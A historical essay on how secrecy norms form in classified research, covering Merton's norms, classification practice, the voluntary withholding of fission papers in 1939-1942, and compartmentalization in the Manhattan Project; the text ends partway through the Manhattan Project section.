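# Secrecy in Classified Research: How Its Norms Form and What They Do to Research, from the Atomic Bomb to AI

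## Openness in science and the basic tools of secrecy

Classified research is scientific and technical work whose results a government keeps secret by law. Government laboratories do much of it, and companies and universities do some under contract. Companies also keep research secret for commercial reasons. States guarded maps, codes and weapons for centuries, but the modern American system grew out of the Second World War and the project to build the atomic bomb. In the decades that followed, nuclear weapons laboratories, code-breaking agencies and closed Soviet institutes worked under similar rules. In recent years, companies that develop artificial intelligence have begun to withhold results they would once have published.

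Laws and contracts explain only part of how people who do classified research behave. A physicist who changes the subject when a friend asks about work is following a secrecy norm, and is probably not thinking of a statute. A secrecy norm is a shared expectation about what people may tell to whom, which colleagues maintain alongside the formal rules. Most scientists first learn the opposite expectation, that they should share their research openly.

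### Findings as common property

The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote the best-known description of that expectation. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) lists four principles that scientists treat as morally binding. Three of them are that scientists judge a claim without regard to who makes it, answer to their peers rather than to private interest, and suspend belief until the evidence is in. The other, which Merton called "communism" in the sense of common ownership, is that a finding belongs to the scientific community and its discoverer has no right to control its use. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. As evidence for the norm, Merton pointed out that scientists disapprove when someone breaks it. For example, the writer Aldous Huxley found the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish selfish and anti-social for leaving important discoveries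 unpublished, even though Cavendish gained nothing by it.

Scientists also have practical reasons to publish. On Merton's account, recognition is the only property a discoverer has in a discovery, and it comes only with publication, which is why scientists fight so bitterly over who was first. Publication also exposes mistakes. Merton thought fraud was virtually absent from science because fellow experts could test every claim, and he saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. His view of fraud looks optimistic now, but publication still lets experts check each other's work. Each published result also gives others something to build on, which was Newton's point about standing on the shoulders of giants. A laboratory that publishes nothing has to find its own ways to recognize discoveries, catch mistakes and share results among its staff.

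Historians object that science was never so open. Vermeir and Margócsy (2012) collect much of the evidence in *States of Secrecy*. Late medieval guilds claimed craft knowledge as their property and handed it down through apprenticeship. In the sixteenth century the Spanish empire used secrecy to protect its monopoly of Atlantic trade. Patents did little to spread knowledge before the American and French revolutions because inventors did not routinely have to disclose how their inventions worked until then. Openness itself may have had self-interested roots. The economic historian Paul David traces it to princely patrons who rewarded scholars for publishing. Science has not become steadily more open since then, either. In a survey that Vermeir and Margócsy cite, the share of scientists who felt safe discussing their ongoing work fell from 50 per cent in 1966 to 26 per cent in 1998.

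This history undermines the idea that secrecy came into science from outside, with the modern state, but it does not refute Merton outright. People can break a norm often and still judge one another by it, and Merton discussed patents and the conflict between common ownership and private property. He was also arguing a case. His essay appeared in an anti-fascist journal during wartime, and *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context* (2007) presents his papers on the subject as a response to arguments on the political left about science and regulation. It seems safest to read common ownership as an ideal that has real effects on reputations and careers.

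### One result, from notebook to locked file

An invented case can illustrate the main tools of official secrecy. A chemist at an American government laboratory tests ceramic seals for an engine. She finds that a trace of a certain metal doubles the life of a seal in hot gas, and she writes the figure in her notebook.

She could take the job only because she holds a *clearance*, which is official permission to receive classified information up to a certain level. An agency grants it after a background check. Under the *need-to-know* rule, even a cleared person receives only the information their task requires. She knows the temperature and pressure of the gas, but nobody has told her what the engine is for.

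The next tool is *classification*, the government's formal marking of information as secret, with legal penalties for disclosure. In *Removing Knowledge*, Galison (2004) follows the procedure in a 1999 US Department of Defense handbook. An authorised official asks whether the government owns or controls the information, whether it falls in a regulated field such as weapons or cryptology, and whether its release could reasonably damage national security. Expected "damage" makes it Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. The official must also identify which details make the project succeed. In this example, the key detail is the trace metal. He marks the result Secret and sets a date, normally within ten years, when the marking will lapse.

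In 2001 only 4,132 American officials could make such an original decision, and 999 of them could use the Top Secret stamp. Most classified documents come about in another way. When a colleague quotes the chemist's figure in a quarterly report, the report takes on the highest marking of any document it draws on. Galison counts 260,678 original classifications in 2001 and 32,760,209 of these derivative ones, or about 126 for each original decision. (Nuclear weapons information, which American law calls Restricted Data, needs no decision at all, because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it.)

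Two floors up, another team has trouble with a leaking pump. Its members hold the same clearance as the chemist, and her additive would solve their problem. They never hear of it because the laboratory practises *compartmentalization*, which means dividing a project into parts whose staff may not exchange information without permission. Someone who knows only one part cannot reveal the whole project, whether to a spy or in careless conversation. But the practice also prevents each team from knowing what useful information the other has.

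The chemist then writes a paper on the general chemistry of ceramic seals, leaving out the engine and the additive. It goes through *prepublication review*, in which an authority or employer inspects a paper before it appears and can delay, change or stop it. The reviewers remove a graph from which a reader might work out the additive. Such cuts are risky because they show an author where the secret lies. According to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), the US Atomic Energy Commission came to prefer "no comment" when dealing with outside writers on the bomb, because censoring a passage would have confirmed that it contained something genuine.

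A chemist doing classified research records a measurement in a notebook, which goes into a safe. If she passes its contents to a foreign power, she faces prosecution under laws that go back to the Espionage Act of 1917. Galison (2010) recounts in *Secrecy in Three Acts* that the act allowed the death penalty for delivering defence secrets to an enemy in wartime. If she were a private inventor, the government could block her patent application with a secrecy order. No outside laboratory has tried to repeat her measurement, so if it is wrong, the few people allowed to read it are the most likely to notice.

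### How a rule becomes a norm

These tools all work poorly if the staff merely tolerate them. Security officers cannot sit in on every conversation, so a secret institution depends on people who would keep quiet anyway. Merton's account of how scientists acquire their norms also fits secrecy, although he did not write it for that purpose. People pass a norm on by precept and example, back it with sanctions, and eventually hold it as a matter of conscience. The German sociologist Georg Simmel adds much of the detail in *The Sociology of Secrecy* (1906), but he drew mainly on religious orders, conspiracies and lodges, so his examples can only suggest what happens in a laboratory.

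The process starts with selection. Vetting keeps out people the agency thinks are likely to talk, and people who could not bear to work without publishing probably do not apply. New members then go through an initiation. Simmel thought oaths and threats of punishment needed no discussion, and was more interested in how secret societies trained novices in silence itself. One order in the Molucca Islands forbade candidates to speak to anyone for weeks. The druids of Gaul kept their teaching in songs that nobody was allowed to write down, so a pupil could take twenty years to memorise them. By the time he knew anything worth betraying, he had long been in the habit of keeping quiet. A laboratory uses the same effect when it gives a recruit harmless material first and sensitive material later.

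Much of the habit of secrecy comes from daily routine. People lock the safe, wear the badge and check who is at the table before they speak, and after some months they do it without thinking. The same happens in commercial laboratories. Vermeir and Margócsy note that scientific journals have advised biotechnology firms on how to instil secrecy in recruits who learned openness at university.

A secrecy rule has become a norm once colleagues enforce it themselves. The Pythagoreans, a secret philosophical society of ancient Greece, held a mock burial for any member who betrayed them and then treated him as dead. In a modern office, people may stop talking when a colleague who has been indiscreet sits down. This can hurt more than an official reprimand, because a researcher in a closed institution has few other people to talk to about the work.

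The last two tools of secrecy are loyalty and pride. Weber argues in *Bureaucracy* that officials in a modern organisation owe loyalty to the purpose of their office rather than to a person, and that values such as state or church often make that purpose seem noble. Simmel explains the role of pride. People value a possession more when others must go without it, as children show when they boast of knowing something that others do not. He thought this typically leads people to assume, wrongly, that everything secret must be important. A researcher who assumes this may overrate secret work and neglect what outsiders have published.

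The steps don't have to come in this order. A group can agree to keep silent before any authority asks it to, as some nuclear physicists did before the United States entered the Second World War, and the law can follow later.

### Protection or rank

People usually explain secrecy as a way to keep valuable information from rivals, and this accounts for much of it. In the Second World War, each side quickly detected and countered the other's radar, and Galison writes that a cutting-edge set from 1943 was obsolete and not worth protecting in 1944. If secrecy only serves to protect valuable information, it should end once the information loses its value.

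Simmel argued that secrecy also arranges people in relation to one another. He describes the Omladina, a Czech secret order that came to light in a trial in 1893. Its leaders were divided into "thumbs" and "fingers". Each thumb had four fingers under him, who knew one another but not the fingers under other thumbs. The first thumb knew all the other thumbs, who did not know each other, and he alone directed the order. This design limited what any one arrested member could reveal. It was also a chain of command, in which a man's place depended on how much he knew. Weber described the modern office as a hierarchy of posts that runs on written files. Vermeir and Margócsy combine the two accounts, arguing that when an institution grades access to its files, secrecy sorts the staff into levels.

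One way to test the two views is to look for secrecy that the value of the content cannot explain. Simmel describes the Amicisten, a German student order of the late eighteenth century, whose statutes swore members to the deepest silence about its symbols and ceremonies but also set out its purpose. Vermeir and Margócsy give the more recent example of governments that kept treating documents as secret after anyone could download them. The protective view does not easily explain such cases, although officials might reply that confirming a leak does further harm.

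Most of the evidence that secrecy ranks people comes from lodges, alchemists and religious orders, and Vermeir and Margócsy concede that Simmel has had virtually no influence on the history of science. In a laboratory, this view is also compatible with the view that secrecy protects information, since a badge can both control entry and mark its wearer's standing. The two views differ most in what they predict when a secret loses its value. Release should be uncontroversial if secrecy only protects, but if it also gives people standing, those who hold the secret lose something when it comes out and will probably find reasons to keep it.

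### How much is secret

Nobody knows how many classified documents exist. In the most quoted estimate for the United States, Galison in 2004 put classified material at five to ten times the size of the open literature in libraries. He estimated the classified material from about 33 million classification actions in 2001, assuming ten pages for each. He estimated the open literature from library figures and the number of American college professors.

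| What Galison compares | Classified | Open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages added in 2001 | 330 million (250 million after declassification) | 60 million (Harvard's libraries) | 4 to 5.5 |
| Pages held | 4 to 8 billion since 1978 | 7.5 billion (Library of Congress) | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| People | 4 million with clearance | 500,000 professors | 8 |

Only the yearly additions and the head count come close to supporting Galison's conclusion; measured by pages held, the classified and open worlds are about the same size. The page count also depends heavily on the assumed number of pages per document. A government commission estimated three in 1994, and at that figure the classified additions for 2001 fall to about 100 million pages, less than twice Harvard's. Galison also checks his estimate against storage costs, but his inputs of $5.5 billion a year and $0.30 per document imply about 18 billion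 documents, not the 7.5 billion pages he reports.

More important, he counts classified documents of every kind, including embassy cables, troop movements and physics. His figures make it plausible that the government's secret writing rivals a great library in size, but they don't show how much of it is science. Shapin reports 53,425 original classification decisions in 2015, about a fifth of the 2001 number, and 52.8 million derivative ones, which copy existing markings. Derivative decisions had grown by more than half since 2001.

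### What historians can see

Secret institutions help historians in one way, because they have to preserve papers that another employer would have thrown away. Once officials declassify a file, it can reach a public archive, and in the United States researchers can request other files under the Freedom of Information Act. Historians also use interviews, memoirs and trial records. Few of them hold a security clearance, and those who do cannot freely publish what they learn. For that reason, Alex Wellerstein, who wrote the history of American nuclear secrecy that Shapin reviews, chose to work without a clearance.

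Declassified files are an unrepresentative sample of all classified files. In 1995 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated with the Department of Energy that the department held 280 million classified pages. Reviewing them all would have taken its reviewers 9,000 years, so someone has to choose which to review first. Galison judged that pressure from industry did more to bring about the releases of the 1990s than requests from historians, scientists or former atomic workers, so the public record may over-represent marketable technology.

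Written records also preserve some events better than others. A security breach leads to an investigation and a thick file, but two researchers who decide not to discuss something leave no record of that decision. Memoirs and interviews have a similar gap, because they come from people who were willing to talk, and those who absorbed the norm of secrecy most completely are the least likely to do so.

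## Physicists stop publishing on fission, 1939–1942

American physicists began keeping results on nuclear fission out of their journals about two years before the army took charge of the work. A few European refugees proposed this because they feared Germany would use new results to build a bomb. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found in December 1938 that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, and they published the discovery almost immediately. The refugees' first attempt to stop publication, in the spring of 1939, failed within weeks. A very similar plan succeeded in the summer of 1940, mainly because the war had changed what physicists stood to lose by joining.

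### Why one number mattered

A neutron is an uncharged particle in an atom's nucleus. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, it releases energy, but a single fission releases far too little to be useful. A bomb or a power station needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from one fission cause others. Each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and each neutron has a probability p of splitting another nucleus before it escapes or some other atom absorbs it. One fission therefore leads to an average of k = νp further fissions, and to kⁿ after n steps. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. At k = 2, eighty steps are enough to split about half a kilogram of uranium.

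If ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, had been 1 or less, no design could have worked, because p, the fraction of those neutrons that cause another fission, cannot exceed 1. At ν = 2, more than half the neutrons must cause another fission, and at 3.5 fewer than a third need to. The historian Weart reconstructed the events from the participants' papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). He reports that physicists at Columbia University estimated ν at about two in March 1939, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. In April a Paris group estimated it at between three and four, and many physicists began to take the possibility of a chain reaction seriously. The true value is about 2.5.

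### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He patented his ideas in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work and suspected that he wanted money from the patent. They also found scientific secrecy alien, which fits Merton's norm of common ownership.

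By January 1939 Szilard was in New York without a job. The leading nuclear physicist at Columbia was Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy. Szilard sent word through their colleague Isidor Rabi that fission work should be kept secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that they both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, whereas he himself wanted to take precautions as if it would happen.

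On 2 February Szilard sent a tentative first appeal to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group. He mentioned the danger of bombs "in the hands of certain governments" but asked for nothing definite, saying he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable that might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on another matter. He remarked that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

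The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's view and arranged for the journal to wait. When they heard about the French note, Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

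While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends went ahead. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, who promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, agreed to take part.

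Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose opinion carried more weight than anyone's, was visiting the United States. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought that nobody could keep truly important results from military experts, since the subject was already public. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the Oxford researcher Ord (2022), Bohr also believed on principle that science had to stay open and above national disputes if the world was to progress. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing, but apparently did not post it at once.

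Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already carried similar news in February. This was a misunderstanding. The news agency Science Service had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium, but these were delayed neutrons, which emerge some seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled to explain and asked again, but Joliot answered that they should publish now. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and the journal published it on 22 April.

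The French later gave other reasons besides the misleading news story. Joliot had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. The group thought a bomb was many years off, if anyone could build one at all, and was more interested in industrial power. To get money for that work, they needed to be first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees loosely attached to Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them.

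### One defector is enough

In a letter of 19 April, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but said it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. This is a coordination problem, because a laboratory that keeps quiet while another publishes the same result has protected nothing and lost the credit. A laboratory may find silence worthwhile if it trusts all the others, but it does better to publish first if it doubts even one.

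Mistaken beliefs made the problem worse. Columbia was the only other group doing a similar experiment, but the French thought scientists everywhere were racing to measure fission neutrons, and Fermi's letter encouraged them to think so. For a while, the two laboratories could have kept their measurements to themselves. Secrecy also hid how well the pact was going. Rabi visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew Columbia's results, and concluded that they had leaked. Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. Pegram relied partly on Rabi's mistake when he decided to publish, and did not know how many laboratories had already agreed to wait.

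But better information might not have been enough. Physicists who see little danger have a reason to publish even when they trust everyone else to stay silent, because they then get all the credit. The French were at least partly in this position. Szilard argued that if the Americans persisted in silence, they would know Joliot's results and he would not know theirs, so he would have to join them. Fermi wasn't convinced. The threat would work only if the Americans stayed silent while Joliot got the credit, and if they soon had results that he needed.

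Weart calls the outcome a disaster. The April paper prompted George Thomson to warn the British government, and physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries. This is good evidence that publication sped up the research, though a successful pact would probably only have delayed it. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, finds that the prospect of an immensely destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939. Ord notes that once Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer knew of fission, they thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. German physicists would still have known what to measure even if a pact had kept the measurement secret.

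### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation showing that a reactor built of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it yet. He and Albert Einstein also used the paper as leverage, telling the White House that it would appear unless the government took an interest in the work. A government committee on uranium met that April, but an admiral merely suggested that the scientists handle secrecy by censoring themselves.

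Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He knew this was a lot to ask of someone who had not yet made a name, and he had proposed a fund to pay young physicists for the sacrifice. In May he also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that ordinary uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb.

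Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these private requests into a system. He knew Szilard well and had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him a seat on its National Research Council. There he proposed that a committee control publication. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the government's official history, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The resulting Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. In an interview, *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), he recalled describing the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He chose people he trusted, none of whom had a clearance. Some colleagues were prejudiced against Szilard, so Breit left him off the list.

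The procedure was prepublication review without government backing. When an editor doubted whether a paper should appear, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit mailed it to the subcommittee's members for comment and told the editor what they had decided. Journals published harmless papers and held back sensitive ones, which Breit circulated to a limited number of people working on the subject. He told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, each with its original date and an acknowledgement of the author's public spirit.

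The date mattered because it settled who had been first. The *Physical Review* sent authors a dated card when a manuscript arrived. Szilard, though the leading advocate of secrecy, was careful to document his priority. He kept his card and his correspondence with Tate, the journal's editor, and Mitchell, its publications manager. A few days after submitting his reactor paper, he found an error, rewrote a page, and mailed himself a photocopy of the new page. In May 1946, when he could publish, he sent Tate that page with its postmark of 21 February 1940 and proposed moving the paper's date from 16 to 21 February.

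The promise was kept for the best-known withheld papers. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), they were among 18 voluntarily withheld letters and articles that Tate forwarded for publication in March 1946. Both appeared that April, and Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. It is harder to tell whether the delay kept younger and less famous authors from getting a job or a promotion.

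Authors had several reasons to comply in 1940 that they had lacked a year earlier. A receipt date protected their claim, and a small expert audience still read the work. The request now came from the National Academy instead of two refugees. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so the system was hard to avoid, and the European laboratories most likely to take the credit had already gone quiet. Most of these reasons made silence easier to accept. The most important reason, which was outside any committee's control, was that France was falling, and this made silence more valuable. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the big laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

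Smyth congratulated American scientists on their "complete cooperation". Such praise is to be expected in an official history, but Weart's account also supports a high rate of compliance. It helped that most physicists went into war work of some kind, and the number of papers referred to the committee soon fell almost to nothing. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little new material that it came out once a month instead of twice. The committee's arrangement formally lasted until at least June 1945, although by then General Leslie Groves's security system governed the bomb project. American cryptographers tried a similar voluntary review decades later.

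### The paper on element 93

The most serious disclosure came just as Breit was writing to editors. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made element 93, later named neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step of the process that Turner had just agreed to keep quiet about. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and saw no connection with fission. A rule that authors must hold back dangerous work depends on their recognising the danger, which an outside reader who had Turner's paper would have done here at once. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the protests helped Breit win support.

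As far as anyone knows, the letter did little harm. Ord finds no sign that the countries that could have used it noticed it at the time. Soviet physicists went back to it three years later, after spies in the United States told them about plutonium. German physicists worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, a month after the letter appeared, but Ord does not connect the two.

### The graphite measurement

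Neutrons from fission move too fast to split uranium efficiently, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows them down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it very low. This meant that graphite, a form of carbon that is relatively easy to obtain, could serve as the moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram then asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi complied.

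Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but they never managed to get enough of it. Publishing the American value would have contradicted the German one and given German physicists a reason to repeat the experiment. Ord suggests that impurities in the graphite may have caused the error, and a second look could have revealed this. Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. That caution seems right, and it would go too far to say that Pegram's request kept Germany from building a reactor.

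The withheld measurement probably helped to keep a German mistake in place, but the claim that it was decisive is speculative. According to Ord, Soviet physicists published correct findings on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without any effect on the Germans. The German programme also had other problems. It mostly tested uranium in layers and did not try the more efficient lattice of uranium pieces set in the moderator until February 1945. Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been a long way from a bomb.

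Secrecy also misled British physicists. Like the Germans, they wrongly rejected graphite, and they learned of their error only when the Americans later told them. The Germans recorded their result in an internal report, so no foreign physicist could see it and point out the mistake. Open publication might have exposed the wrong number within months, but with both sides silent, it went uncorrected in Germany for the rest of the war.

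### What the silence gave away

In April 1940 Szilard drafted another appeal to Joliot, mentioning reports that Germany was blocking publications on uranium and working on it in secret. He took German silence as a reason for the Allies to keep quiet too. Soviet physicists later drew a similar conclusion about the United States.

The story usually centres on Georgii Flerov, who with Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron hitting them. They expected American physicists to respond, and none did. Flerov reasoned that the physicists who should have been interested were no longer free to publish and must be working on a bomb. The evidence is third-hand. The bookseller Ptak quotes the American physicist Herbert York, who was repeating a recollection by Igor Golovin, a biographer of the head of the Soviet project. Golovin said the complete lack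 of an American response was one of the things that convinced "the Soviets" of an American bomb project. His recollection supports the claim that the Soviets inferred a bomb project from the silence, but not that Flerov was the one who did so.

Ord, who does not name Flerov, dates the Soviet realisation to 1940 and says it came from the disappearance of prominent names from the journals. But there was hardly a bomb project to detect in 1940. Even by November 1941, Smyth reports, the American government had approved only about $300,000 for uranium research, against several million for the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar. A reader who noticed missing physicists that early would mostly have been seeing the effects of other war work. Missing names were much better evidence of a bomb project in 1942, the year Shapin says the army launched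 the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union expanded its own programme that year, but its spies were also at work, so it is hard to say how much the missing names contributed.

Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving this clue. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, which should have made the gap in publications less obvious. But by then many of the physicists whose names readers looked for were doing war work and had nothing harmless to publish.

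## The Manhattan Project: compartments and the Los Alamos colloquium

Gregory Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published about uranium, but it left them free to talk to one another. They lost much of that freedom after the army took over the bomb project in 1942 and put Leslie Groves, an officer in its Corps of Engineers, in charge. Groves imposed strict compartmentalization. He relaxed it at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists there needed to talk freely. The two arrangements existed side by side until the end of the war, so the project offers some evidence about what each protected and what problems it caused.

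### Compartments by site, rank and document

The largest compartments were whole sites. Seidel writes in *Here's your damned organization chart* that researchers at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew only about their own part of the work. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Production workers at both places did not know what the product was for.

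Within a site, what people knew depended on their rank. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers and junior engineers usually wore a red or blue badge and learned only what their task required. Senior scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the project was building an atomic bomb. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Secrecy also affected where plants were built. In an interview at the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a speaker recalls that the big plutonium reactors went to Washington State partly because radioactive traces from a Tennessee site would have reached Knoxville and revealed the work.

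According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the Los Alamos library kept a list of people who could see all or part of the secret documents. A group leader could give someone access to a particular document, and a division leader could give any cleared person general access by writing a recommendation. Oppenheimer had set the test for access by June 1943. People could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or make it easier for them to keep secrets, which was a looser standard than strict need-to-know.

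In practice, the staff were often careless. Each week, night patrols confiscated about thirty documents that scientists had forgotten to lock up. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the first filing cabinets had ordinary padlocks, and that anyone could tilt a cabinet back and pull the papers out through a gap under the bottom drawer.

### Groves's reasons

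Groves's main reason was security. He feared that an enemy network could reconstruct the project from stray phrases and place names. He applied the same reasoning to the press. The blog post *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) reproduces a passage of his memoir in which he says that nothing should appear in print that disclosed vital information or drew attention to any phase of the project. He was particularly concerned about publications that might reach an enemy agent, or a reader who knew enough science to guess the rest.

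He also thought that compartments made people concentrate. The museum sums up the rule for nearly everyone except the top scientists at Los Alamos as "Stick to your knitting!" This was reasonable for much of the project. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components. A builder could pour concrete at Hanford without knowing any nuclear physics. Need-to-know is much harder to apply to research, because a physicist trying to find out whether a design will work often can't say in advance what he needs to know.

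Compartments also gave Groves power. Only he knew the whole project, much like the "first thumb" in the Czech secret order that Simmel described. The intelligence organisations he set up reported directly to him, and congressional leaders agreed to secret budgets that the legislature did not oversee.

John Manley, a physicist who had helped Oppenheimer plan Los Alamos, asked for a liaison with Oak Ridge, but Groves had him write out a list of questions instead. Manley sent the list with a letter of complaint, which Los Alamos National Laboratory published in a collection of wartime documents in 1983. He wrote that he could not understand why Groves felt that a liaison officer would be competing with him. He also explained why the laboratory needed the information. For example, it could not divide a small amount of plutonium sensibly among its experiments without knowing when more would arrive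 and how much. The letter gives only Manley's view of Groves's feelings, but a worry about competition is hard to explain by security alone.

### The bargain over the colloquium

Oppenheimer accepted much of the case for secrecy. In March 1943 he told a planning meeting that if the scientists handled secrecy badly, the authorities would clamp down so hard that many scientists would leave. He had already asked Groves to assign the laboratory an army intelligence officer.

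Groves first wanted to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer did not much mind, but many of the people he was trying to recruit objected strongly. Groves backed down, though he reserved the right to impose military control later. Robert Bacher, whom Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit from the radar project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that his letter of acceptance would also serve as his resignation, effective the day the army took over. Oppenheimer's *Letters and Recollections* (1980) recounts the dispute. The scientists could bargain because the army needed them and could not easily replace them, whereas a pipefitter at Oak Ridge had no such leverage.

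The colloquium came out of the same kind of bargaining. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, suggested a weekly technical meeting. It began in May 1943 under Edward Teller and met on Tuesday evenings. Groves called it a major security hazard and complained that the scientists discussed the overall project too much. Oppenheimer replied that it raised morale, and that people who understood the work would better understand why they had to keep it secret.

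Under their compromise, staff members (the scientists) could attend the colloquium, but technicians and other non-staff could not. Groves also barred discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Oak Ridge or the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's main research centre in Chicago. The Department of Energy notes that this information was vital to Los Alamos. Los Alamos did not regulate ordinary conversation, but it urged everyone to think before speaking.

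In *Innovation Through Teamwork*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, two veterans describe the meetings. Haskell Sheinberg recalls that speakers reported their progress, listed their main problems and asked who could help. Ben Diven remembers an audience of hundreds and says that everything was open to discussion. His memory conflicts with the list of barred subjects, unless he was thinking only of the laboratory's own work. Most of the audience would never have noticed the rules if the speakers followed them.

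The colloquium also helped to teach secrecy. In July 1943 Oppenheimer read out a letter in which President Roosevelt thanked the scientists and stressed the need to protect the project. According to Seidel, the laboratory's own governing board had asked for the letter, both to emphasise secrecy and to raise morale.

Oppenheimer conceded that free talk inside the laboratory required tight controls on contact with outsiders. Security staff censored personal mail from December 1943 and listened to some long-distance telephone calls. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Feynman's wife kept mentioning the censor in her letters, and the censors told him to make her stop. When he wrote to ask her to stop, they returned his letter because he was not allowed to mention censorship either.

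The scientists also helped to mislead outsiders. In April 1943 Oppenheimer proposed spreading a story in the area that the laboratory was developing an electrical rocket, to explain the loud noises. In May he tried to disguise the disappearance of physicists' names from the journals by asking Wolfgang Pauli, a theorist in Princeton who was not doing war work, to write papers and publish them under the names of colleagues at Los Alamos. Pauli replied that he needed his few results to show his funders that he was working. He also doubted that the enemy would be fooled, since a physicist who published a paper could still be doing war work on the side.

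### Condon's resignation

Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist and Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned on 26 April 1943, after less than six weeks on the project and shortly before the colloquium began. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant trying to do "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". The encyclopedia article *Edward Condon* traces the conflict to Groves's objection to a conversation between Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory. Condon expected the security rules to make him depressed and ineffective, and thought he would be more useful at Westinghouse.

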